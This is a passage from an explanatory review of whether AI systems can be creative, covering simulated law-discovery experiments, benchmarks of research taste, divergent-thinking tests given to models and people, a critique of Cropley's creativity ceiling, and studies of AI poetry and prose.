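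He also thinks a creative machine may need strong beliefs about how the world should be, like Kepler's belief that the sun was central. Leslie adds the example of Michael Faraday, whose Christian faith in an orderly creation led him to look for unity among forces that seemed separate. A model could pick up such a belief from old books. But the belief cannot have been enough, because many of Faraday's contemporaries shared his faith and did not discover the electromagnetic field.

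Some experimental evidence supports Zahavy's doubts. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave an AI model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. Zhang reports that the model learned something, but it came up with a different law of gravity for each system, and every one was wrong. Successful prediction therefore does not guarantee that a model has found the simple rule behind the data. But this was a specialised model of orbits, not a general language model that can form a hypothesis, test it and try again.

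Mullainathan is more impressed by AI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. He calls it a real conceptual advance that introduced some new, small abstractions, though it did so by combining ideas from the existing literature. The largest mathematical results so far don't settle whether AI can build new theory, which is the same question that relativity raises in physics.

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. As of July 2026, they knew of no AI discovery of the third kind. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging which ideas are worth years of work, rather than to a lack of creativity, since new ideas are easy to produce. Great physicists seldom write down how they judge this, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards the consensus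 of a field, whereas Einstein spent about a decade on relativity.

If they are right, the usual cutoff experiment leaves out the most important step, which is deciding which facts need a new explanation. A researcher who gives the model a list of puzzling observations has already made that decision.

### Laws of invented worlds

One way to test stronger models is to disguise old discoveries. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, removes the specialist vocabulary from established scientific concepts and presents them as puzzles. A model may still recognise a familiar solution. Researchers can avoid this by inventing laws for the model to discover, since no text contains them.

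*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. ARIA created five virtual worlds, each with about five rules unlike anything on Earth, and kept the details secret so that future models could not learn them. An AI system called Albert had up to 24 hours in each world and three to six simulated instruments. After some exploration, one part of Albert proposed hypotheses and experiments, another chose which to try, and a third ran the experiment. The parts repeated this until Albert submitted a theory.

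ARIA ran Albert with several language models, three times per world, and counted the correct rules in the best run.

| World | Rules found with GPT-5.5 | Rules found with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Ecology | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Genetics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Physics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |

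GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 on ARIA's scale from 0 to 1, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.64. If every world had exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 rules and Gemini at most 16. The scoring didn't penalize wrong rules, but it gave no credit for partly correct ones. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months of model releases.

These results count against the broad claim that language models can only restate rules they have already seen. Albert had to propose explanations for unfamiliar results and design experiments to test them, which is abduction in Peirce's sense. It did this without a body or any experience of the worlds beyond its instruments.

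A narrower version of Zahavy's claim survives. Albert could collect plenty of data, while Einstein began with almost no anomalies. Albert also knew there were hidden rules to find, so the experiment did not test whether it would question a theory that already worked. Because the rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether any of them required a new concept, as general relativity did, or only an unusual combination of familiar ones. A harder experiment would give a system a very accurate but wrong theory of its world, a limited number of measurements, and no hint of the error.

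### What a pass would show

According to *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that a system able to pass Hassabis's test would be a superintelligence, not merely an AGI, because Einstein was so exceptional. He has a point that the test is too demanding for AGI, since nearly all humans would fail it. But a system that passed would only match the best human performance in a single domain, which falls well short of superintelligence. *The Einstein Test* concludes more cautiously that such a machine would "at the least match" some of the greatest human minds.

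A clean pass would still be very important. If the system were a language model and its training cutoff were early enough, a pass would refute the view that language models are structurally incapable of such a jump. It would also show that a machine can be creative in Boden's psychological sense at the highest level people have reached. But general relativity is within human reach and comprehension, since a human discovered it and physics students learn it every year.

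Only a long series of passes would support the degree reading. A single system that reproduced relativity, evolution by natural selection and dozens of other breakthroughs from the knowledge of their times would have a range that no single scientist has had. Support for the reach reading would require a good theory that people have not found, which the historical test cannot provide. A system that passed the test could then work from everything physicists know now on a problem such as reconciling general relativity with quantum mechanics. Even if it succeeded, people might have solved the problem later without it, as they might with the Riemann hypothesis.

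## Proposing and choosing research ideas

If Shalyt and colleagues are right that new ideas are easy to produce and hard to judge, it helps to treat proposing an idea, choosing it over the alternatives and carrying it out as separate abilities. In mathematics a failed attempt often takes little time, so Claude could try 650 ideas on the Riemann hypothesis and drop them all. In most sciences an attempt takes months, so a researcher has to choose which ideas to try before knowing the results. AI researchers call skill at choosing "research taste", and since 2024 several groups have tried to measure it in language models.

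### Ideas on paper and in practice

The best-known early experiments come from Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. The researchers wrote new project ideas and reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system looked up relevant papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible than the experts' ideas.

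Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources. Each expert spent over 100 hours on the work and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. The table gives the average change in score (on a scale from 1 to 10) from proposal to finished project.

| Rating | AI ideas | Experts' ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
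| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

As written proposals, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. After the experiments they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, but this difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse.

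*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, which reconstructs the study's reasoning, reports that the researchers ruled out as the cause any changes made by the people who carried out the projects. It attributes the problem to the ideas and to how reviewers judge them. The reviewers had been too generous to the AI ideas in particular. Reviewers of any proposal have to guess how its experiments will turn out, but the scores for the experts' ideas barely moved on three of the four measures once the projects were finished.

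The way the system chose its ideas may be one reason. Suppose an idea's score on paper is its real quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Then on average half of a high-scoring idea's lead over the average idea is error. An idea that has beaten thousands of others on paper has a bigger lead, so its score should drop more once its real quality is known. Here a model ranked the ideas and people reviewed them, so this explanation works only if both overrated ideas with the same misleading features, such as a confident plan. Some ideas may also look new because experts had thought of them but expected them to fail. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes that early AI ideas were often less feasible or less well grounded than people's.

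The models in these studies are now more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI can propose today, but the studies still show how unreliable ratings of proposals can be. Reviewers can only guess at a proposal's value, and even the novelty scores for the AI ideas fell by a full point when reviewers rated the finished papers, although an idea does not become less new when it fails. Perhaps these reviewers could see more clearly what each method shared with older ones, or perhaps poor results led them to rate everything about a project lower.

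### Choosing the next experiment

By autumn 2026 the best models were choosing experiments better than experts did on problems where every result came back as a score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight open-ended problems in AI research to 20 models and 24 human experts. Participants described an experiment in words, and the same separate Claude model programmed it, ran it and reported the score to each of them. They then decided what to try next. Each attempt at a problem had up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip and five days overall.

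Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight problems secret, but they published a similar, unused one. The aim is to select 500 million tokens of web text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A small model trained on the selection is then scored on how well it predicts text in all nine, with each language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving every language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text four or five times. A researcher has to guess whether that is better than giving Zulu less, test the guess and reconsider.

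Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how much computing each participant needed to reach a given score. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the efficiency of the best expert attempt on each problem, although the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and had spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the subject beforehand.

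The model leads because it wasted fewer experiments. Faster thinking doesn't explain the lead, since the measure counts the time that experiments ran, not the time spent thinking about them. But the measure doesn't reflect how far a model ends up beyond the expert's score. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months. The claim about superhuman creativity concerns the quality of what a mind produces, so the growth in final scores is probably more relevant.

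Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. A "tuned" submission followed a known recipe, a "composed" one joined known parts, a "modified" one changed the structure of a part, and an "invented" one contained a part found nowhere in the literature. None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. Better attempts tended to compose and modify more, so the models succeeded through what Boden would call combinational creativity.

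The experts' submissions in the same test contained no inventions either, so the test doesn't show that people invent while machines only recombine. Of the experts' submissions, 20 percent were tuned, 72 percent composed and 8 percent modified. Either the problems didn't require invention, or 40 hours of computing is too little for invention to be worthwhile.

Older models such as OpenAI's o1 often just adjusted the settings of their first solution. Newer models keep improving their solutions for longer. After 30 hours of computing, 43 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's attempts were still getting better, compared with 21 percent of GPT-5's. But the best human experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling a real improvement from luck. They began by measuring how much a score varies when the same experiment is repeated, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable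 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

A researcher has to predict results to choose well without running anything. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from the study, along with the earlier results from the same attempt, and asked them to predict the next score. Repeating the last score gives a baseline forecast, and chance variation in the results limits how accurate any forecast can be. The best models have closed about half the gap between that baseline and the estimated limit.

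### Judging proposals with no result to go by

Models do much worse at judging which of two projects is the better idea when no experiment will settle it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this with AI safety research proposals. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. A model had to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

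The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred answer in 60 percent of the 92 pairs, while other researchers' scores agreed with that answer 77 percent of the time. If 19 people tossed coins for 92 pairs, the luckiest would be expected to get about 60 percent, so Fable 5's score alone is weak evidence of skill. It probably had some, since its score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it was allowed to think longer. The other 18 models' scores could all easily have come from guessing.

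Some of the failure comes from the models' habit of concentrating on how well each proposal answered its question, rather than from a general lack of judgment. The instructions told judges not to do this, but the models did it when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 31 percent of those pairs, and on 47 percent when Baig and colleagues hid the question. On pairs that answered different questions, it was right 69 percent of the time with the questions shown, not far below the 76 percent for people. There were only 18 same-question pairs, so the exact figures mean little, but most of the other models showed the same pattern.

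Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The models' answers matched the researchers' preferences moderately well, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51, but were almost unrelated to the models' own preferences. So the models could recognise the more novel idea, but its novelty hardly affected which proposal they preferred. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* mentions a similar finding, that AI reviews of papers give less weight to novelty than experts' reviews do.

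In December 2025 Baig and colleagues had also entered two AI proposals in a real selection meeting. They had a model write 40 and picked the two they liked best. The people at the meeting did not know that an AI had written them. The other proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Of the 74 proposals, one of the AI's came last and the other came 37th. A middling place among professionals is respectable for the model as a proposer, but people had chosen which of its proposals to enter.

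### Why the results differ

Feedback explains part of the difference. In *TasteVal*, a bad guess takes a few hours and gets a score, so a researcher can recover from it. In *TASTE* and the first Stanford study, there is a single judgment and no feedback to correct it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this explanation on four of their problems by hiding the scoring method and all the scores. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither fall is statistically significant, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so these figures may understate how well the models compare with people. In almost every attempt, the models built their own tests to replace the missing ones rather than giving up.

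The judgments also differ. Someone deciding what to try next on the Zulu problem already knows what would count as success, while someone comparing two safety proposals has to decide which problem matters more, whether anybody could solve it in four months and what a result would change. Jaffe and Sherburn count picking problems as part of research taste but do not measure that part. Discussing *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers behind it distinguishes taste where results are easy to verify from taste where they are not, and doubts that training a model on one hard-to-verify task would easily improve it on others.

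A model can outscore the experts in *TasteVal*, but *TASTE* measures only how well it agrees with ten researchers. A far wiser judge would therefore lose a point whenever it disagreed with them because it saw something they had missed. Before any discussion, the researchers' own preferences matched 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. In 17 percent of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. More often, they expected different experimental results or weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

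It is very unlikely that the models score badly because their judgment is better than the researchers'. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, some models changed their estimate of which was better by up to 25 percentage points on average, which a good judge would not do. Still, this kind of test could not detect superhuman taste if it existed.

Other groups have looked for a firmer standard. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) used the rate at which papers gain citations. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from machine-learning papers and used peer reviewers' soundness scores for those papers. As in the second Stanford study, the reviewers had at least seen the finished work. But citations and reviews also reflect the opinions of other researchers, who may be slow to appreciate ideas that break with their field's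 habits.

### Taste and general ability

The argument for superhuman creativity assumes that creativity follows from intelligence. *TasteVal* supports this assumption for choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models' efficiency with their scores on an index of general capability compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Since December 2025, efficiency has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, and the data fit this trend closely. The skill may have improved along with general capability, without laboratories training for it directly.

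*TASTE* shows nothing similar. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56 percent, and the much stronger Opus 5 scored 51. Five successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 5, scored 54, 45, 49, 55 and 51 percent, although Opus 5 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 on the four *TasteVal* problems where Jaffe and Sherburn compared them directly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent and very unwise, good at extremely hard problems and bad at working out what the user wanted.

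This counts against the simple version of the premise, in which every part of creativity rises with general ability at about the same rate. Factor studies, which check whether scores on many tasks rise together, test this more directly. The premise isn't refuted altogether. With 92 pairs and human agreement of only 77 percent, *TASTE* could easily miss a slow improvement. Models may also be weak at choosing problems mainly because developers have few clear results to train them on. In that case, a more intelligent system would not automatically choose better, but a system with the right training might.

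Choosing well matters more as ideas become easier to propose. Suppose a system generates 4,000 ideas and a judge picks a winner by knockout, which takes about 12 rounds. If the judge picks the better idea in 60 percent of matches, the best idea wins the tournament about 0.2 percent of the time, since 0.6^12 is about 0.002. If the judge is right 77 percent of the time, the best idea wins about 4 percent of the time. In practice, an outstanding idea would probably win its matches more easily, but people would still throw away many good ideas. A judge who was right 95 percent of the time would find the best idea more than half the time. A machine with judgment that good could therefore go well beyond human science using only ideas that people are able to propose. So far, the models show no sign of such judgment where experiments can't guide them.

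## Creativity tests given to people and to models

Experts may need months to judge a research idea, but psychologists' creativity tests take minutes and require no special knowledge, so thousands of people and models can answer the same questions. Most of these tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied answers to an open question. This is the first phase of creative work, before anyone selects the ideas worth keeping, so the tests largely leave out the judgment needed to choose research projects.

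### How the tests work

In the alternate uses task, people get a common object, such as a brick, and name unusual uses for it. Building a house with the brick would score low, and using it as a paperweight would score higher. Scorers can count the ideas and the categories they belong to, and rate how detailed and how original each idea is. Human judges used to rate originality, but researchers now often leave this to a language model trained on human ratings. One such scorer's ratings have a correlation of 0.81 with people's, according to Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*

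In the divergent association task, people name ten nouns that are as different from one another in meaning as possible. Software represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers based on which other words appear near it in a huge collection of texts. The semantic distance between two words with vectors a and b is

1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and it is close to 1 for words that people use in similar contexts. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "shoes" and "soccer", which are closer together than "rosemary" and "prickle". The score is the average distance over all pairs of words, times 100. Three words make three pairs, so if their distances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 100 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 80.

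People average about 80, though the figure depends on who takes the test. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) report a human average of 76.95 in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, while Zhuo and colleagues report 80.86 for 26,585 people. A model scoring 79 would be above the human average in the first study and below it in the second.

### Average people and the most creative people

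*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) has the largest human sample, 100,000 people from five English-speaking countries, half of them women, with equal numbers from five age groups. They found the test's website through news articles, social media or word of mouth, so they may have been more interested in creativity than most people. Each model took the test 500 times. Several models released between January 2023 and June 2025 beat the human average, but none reached the average of the top half of people.

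If scores follow a normal distribution, the average of the top half of people is at about the 79th percentile. A model can fall short of that and still beat three quarters of people, so the comparison does not show that half of humanity is still more creative than the machines. When the researchers made GPT-4's choice of words more random, it averaged 85.6, which was higher than 72 percent of the human scores.

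Shen and Uzzi (2026), in *Human versus Machine Creativity*, also found that models scored close to the human average but below the best people. *Beating the Bot* (2026), an article about the study in the University of Hong Kong's HKU Bulletin, reports an average score of about 79 for both 10,000 people and 200,000 model responses. People's scores ranged from about 35 to 95, while models' scores ranged only from 70 to 85. GPT-4 averaged slightly above 85 in the other study, so the upper limit for models evidently depends on the model and its settings.

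Neither study's scores account for how often a model repeats words across lists. GPT-4-turbo included the word "ocean" in more than 90 percent of its lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4 percent of theirs. A model that gave the same ten excellent words every time would keep its high score, because the test measures variety only within each list.

Tests of idea generation give similar results overall. PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* describes a meta-analysis of 17 experiments, some with professional designers, published between January 2022 and January 2025. It found that AI had not outperformed people.

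### Whether newer models score higher

*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 beat 96 percent of people on the association task when it always chose the most probable next word. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) tested 14 models in February and March 2025 and found no rise in creative performance over the previous 18 to 24 months. Zhuo and colleagues' study, published in October 2026, covers 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

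The table compares some of the models with people on the association task. For the last three rows, the averages follow from Zhuo and colleagues' regression, and the percentiles assume that human scores are normally distributed.

| Models | Source and date | Position among people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Chen and Ding, 2023 | 96th percentile |
| GPT-4 | Cropley, 2023 | 83rd percentile |
| GPT-4o | Haase and colleagues, February 2025 | 43rd percentile |
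| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Haase and colleagues, February 2025 | 82nd percentile |
| Five ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.4 | Zhuo and colleagues, October 2026 | Average of 77, about the 27th percentile |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | Zhuo and colleagues, October 2026 | Average of 79, about the 38th percentile |
| Kimi 2.6 | Zhuo and colleagues, October 2026 | Average of 83, about the 65th percentile |

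The studies used different instructions, settings and groups of people, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the rows show no sign of the steady improvement that models have shown in mathematics or programming.

The evidence from the alternate uses task is weaker. All 14 models that Haase and colleagues tested beat the average person, but only 3 of 1,061 responses reached the human top 10 percent. These responses seem to be whole lists of uses rather than single ideas. The average of a long list is rarely extreme, so a model could have had some outstanding ideas without reaching the top tenth. Haase and colleagues also compared originality scores for five objects with GPT-4's scores from March 2023. The average had risen from 3.22 to 3.67, a large difference, but with so few objects it narrowly missed statistical significance. It is therefore uncertain whether scores rose,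 but the result gives little reason to think they had stopped rising.

Zhuo and colleagues compared models by size instead of release date. The models ranged from 14 million to an estimated 2.4 trillion parameters, and each took the association task 700 times. Larger models did better at first, but the gains then disappeared, and the fitted curve peaks at about 95 billion parameters. The decline after that may not be real, because the researchers fitted a quadratic curve, which must fall after it levels off, and had to guess the sizes of the closed models. Gains from size also diminished when the models wrote film synopses.

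One explanation is that creativity does not rise with general ability. Another is that these tests miss the kinds of creativity that have improved. Zhuo and colleagues suggest a third, that the extra training that makes large models more helpful also affects how varied their answers are. None of the studies includes models as strong as Claude Opus 5.5, which in *TasteVal* chose experiments more efficiently than experts did. The newest models may therefore score differently.

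### Drawings and networks of words

Image generators have done worse than language models, though on a different test. For *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity* (Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues, 2025), 27 artists and 26 other people looked at 12 abstract shapes, imagined pictures based on them, and chose one picture to draw. The image generator Stable Diffusion, adjusted to imitate the participants' drawing style, worked from the same shapes. Its instructions included a participant's idea in one condition but not in the other. Then 255 people rated the pictures without knowing where they came from.

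The artists had the highest combined creativity score, 0.42 points ahead of the other people, 0.51 ahead of the model with human ideas and 0.97 ahead of the model on its own. Human ideas therefore closed nearly half the gap between the model and the artists, and made the model's pictures about as creative as those of the non-artists. The model seems to have been weakest at thinking of something to draw. However, people had imagined several pictures and picked one, while the model could not compare ideas before it drew. The result applies only to this model, and a system that proposed many ideas and chose among them might do better.

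Rondini and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the pictures. It gave higher scores overall, and its scores for human and machine pictures did not differ significantly. If they had relied on its ratings alone, they would have reported no significant gap.

Domanti and colleagues tested whether originality goes with the same mental organisation in a model as it does in people. Researchers can map a person's associations as a network by, for instance, asking them to name as many animals as possible and linking the animals that tend to follow each other. More creative people tend to have more flexible networks, with shorter paths between words and fewer separate clusters. The researchers compared ChatGPT-4o with 81 psychology students, whom they had split into more and less creative groups.

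ChatGPT-4o had a more rigid network than both the more creative and the less creative students. Its ideas were less original than those of the more creative students, as its rigidity would suggest, but more original than those of the less creative students. This is only one model, but it shows that a model can reach an original answer in a way that would be unusual for a person, so psychologists cannot assume that a test of people measures the same thing in a machine.

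### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, thinks that better models of the present type will not overtake the best people, because of how they choose words. His 2025 argument, as Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains it, starts from the standard definition of creativity as novelty combined with effectiveness. A language model assigns each possible next word a probability p. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is very probable, so it fits well but surprises nobody. "Growling cloud" would be a surprise but makes little sense. Cropley therefore sets effectiveness equal to p and novelty equal to 1 − p, and multiplies them:

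C = p(1 − p) = p − p² = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)².

A square is never negative, so C is at most 1/4, which it reaches only when p is 1/2. Cropley places this maximum at the boundary between everyday amateur creativity and professional work. In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), he says that AI "can never reach professional or expert standards under current design principles".

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on equating effectiveness with probability. Every word a novelist writes also has some probability, given the words before it. If that probability measured how well the word works, the best line in *Hamlet* could not score above 0.25 either. Cropley avoids this by assuming that people can combine high novelty with high effectiveness and that a model can't. So he assumes the difference between people and machines rather than deriving it from the calculation.

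Cropley's formula gives too low a score when an unlikely choice is effective, as AlphaGo's Move 37 was. A human player had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of making that move, so the formula would give it a creativity score of about 0.0001. AlphaGo still played it because the program separately evaluated whether a move would help it win.

The formula needs two quantities instead of one, e for how well an answer works and h for the probability that a person would give it. Creativity in Cropley's sense is then e(1 − h), which can get arbitrarily close to 1 because an answer can work perfectly even if hardly anyone would give it. A model trained only to imitate human text tends to favour answers that people are likely to give. Training on outcomes, such as won games or correct proofs, makes answers that work well more probable, whether or not people would have thought of them.

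Searching and checking can get around the limit even without further training. If only one in a thousand of a model's attempts is both new and excellent, the chance of at least one such success in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99 percent. A reliable checker can then pick it out. Claude's 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis were part of such a search.

The argument also confuses the probability of single words with that of a whole text. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* explains that a language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. If each word of a 100-word passage has a probability of 0.9, the passage has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. A sequence of unsurprising words can therefore be a text that nobody has written before. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) avoids this confusion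 by defining creativity over complete outputs, which must be coherent, varied and not memorised. By that definition, an output can be both fully coherent and fully original.

Improbable wording is also not a good measure of novelty that matters. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), readers did not find most highly unusual expressions creative, and they found some fairly common ones creative. But they were more likely to call an expression creative if a person had written it than if GPT-5 or Claude 4.1 had, so Cropley could be right that there was a gap between people and models in 2025 but wrong about its cause.

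Cropley's argument describes a real tendency in models that answer once, with nothing to check the answer against. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (*Beyond Divergent Creativity*, 2026) gave models a cue such as "unity" and asked for ten nouns that were related to it but as different from one another as possible. The more advanced models tended to choose more relevant but less varied words than the smaller ones. Dolan notes that Cropley's theory assumes simple ways of choosing words and treats novelty as the opposite of effectiveness. The theory therefore doesn't limit systems that search, check their results and learn from them. How far such systems can go in fiction or music, where there are few reliable checks, is a separate question.

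### What the tests leave out

A model may do well on a published test because the test was in its training data. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues could not rule this out, since companies do not disclose what they train on. Haase and colleagues found that naming the association task in the instructions raised the models' average from the 53rd to the 60th percentile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from the 49th to the 78th. The name may have prompted it to use advice it had learned about the test, or just made the goal clearer. Either way, a few words in the instructions cannot have changed its creativity that much.

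Another problem with the association task is that choosing words at random works very well. Nakajima and colleagues drew nouns at random from a dictionary database and scored these lists in the same way as the models' lists. No family of models beat the random lists at any setting. Chen and Ding, using an older method of calculating distances, had also found that random nouns generally did best. People have to resist their habits of association to name unrelated words, so success may indicate something about their creativity, but a computer can succeed by using a random number generator.

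Automatic scoring of the alternate uses task may also be misleading. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban (2025) describe a scoring bias towards models' writing style, which could make the models' ideas appear more original than they are. To separate style from content, they reworded answers from seven models to sound more human.

Even for people, it is unclear how well the tests predict creative achievement. Haase and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which divergent thinking had an average correlation of 0.27 with other measures related to creativity, which means it accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in them. Beautiful Minds' *Why AI can't be creative yet* reports a much higher figure. In a study that followed schoolchildren into adulthood, scores on the psychologist E. Paul Torrance's creativity tests explained just under half of the variation in creative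 achievement. The meta-analysis is probably the better general guide because it combines many studies, but the study of schoolchildren suggests that some tests predict much more than others.

Test scores may be linked even more weakly to achievement in machines. In Zhuo and colleagues' results, a group of ChatGPT models scored below the average person. Those results appeared three days before OpenAI announced its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. A different and stronger model found the proof, and it might also score higher on the test, but nobody would have predicted such a proof from earlier models' association scores.

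The tests would also have trouble detecting a superhuman mind. A percentile shows only how many people did worse, so a model slightly better than everyone and a model vastly better than everyone would both score 100. Scores on the association task aren't capped at the top of the human range, but their practical maximum is about 110, and a high score can be due to chance. On the alternate uses task, raters can reward an idea only if they understand why it is good. An 11th-century rater, for example, would probably give a low score to using a metal pipe as part of an air conditioner.

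At most, a very high score would support the view that a machine exceeds humans in degree on one component of creativity. It could not show that the machine's ideas were beyond human reach or comprehension, since human answers and judgments define the scale. *Creative Priming* (2026) explains why researchers rarely try to measure more than this. They can check whether an idea is new to a model by comparing it with the model's earlier answers, but it is nearly impossible to confirm that an idea is new in all of history. The exceptions are known unsolved problems whose solutions people can verify, such as open conjectures in mathematics.

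## Stories, poems and the sameness of AI writing

No program can check a poem the way Lean checks a proof. Readers decide whether it is good, and they often disagree. In blind comparisons of short pieces, readers now often prefer AI's work to people's, and in one experiment even trained writers preferred it. AI does less well when researchers look at many of its pieces together, because the pieces tend to resemble one another.

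### Poems without names

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, collected five poems by each of ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky. They had ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model, write five more in each poet's style and used the first five it produced. When 1,634 people guessed whether poems were by a human or the AI, they were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 696 people rated ten of the poems, five by the AI and five by humans. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale, and each of them scored higher than every human poem. Of the 14 qualities rated, only originality showed no significant difference.

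In the guessing experiment, about 90 percent of participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery think these readers liked the AI poems because they were easy to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis accepts this explanation but rejects the paper's title. In *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he sets aside one AI poem that copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, 42 consisted of four-line stanzas, and nearly all had the same few rhythms and rhyme schemes. The participants could not tell the poems apart, but they would have been right about 88 percent of the time if they had attributed every Shakespearean sonnet, single couplet and set of conventionally rhymed four-line stanzas to ChatGPT.

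Davis thinks it is close to an objective truth that a real Whitman poem is better than ChatGPT's imitation, although he allows that preferring the cheerful imitation may be perfectly reasonable. Readers' first impressions matched critical opinion poorly long before AI. Davis recalls an experiment, described in 1929, in which the critic I. A. Richards gave students poems without the poets' names. Many of them praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes and disliked a sonnet by John Donne.

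A newer experiment used more experienced readers. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates judged poems by established poets and by an AI poet that researchers had developed in a workshop. They labelled 54 percent of the human poems and 52 percent of the AI poems as human. With only 150 judgments of each type of poem, a real difference of ten percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The readers judged only whether a human or an AI had written each poem, so the result does not show whether they thought the AI's poems were as good.

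### Expert readers and fine-tuned models

The most informative comparison of prose is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three AI models from 2024 did the same task with the same instructions and sample passages. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

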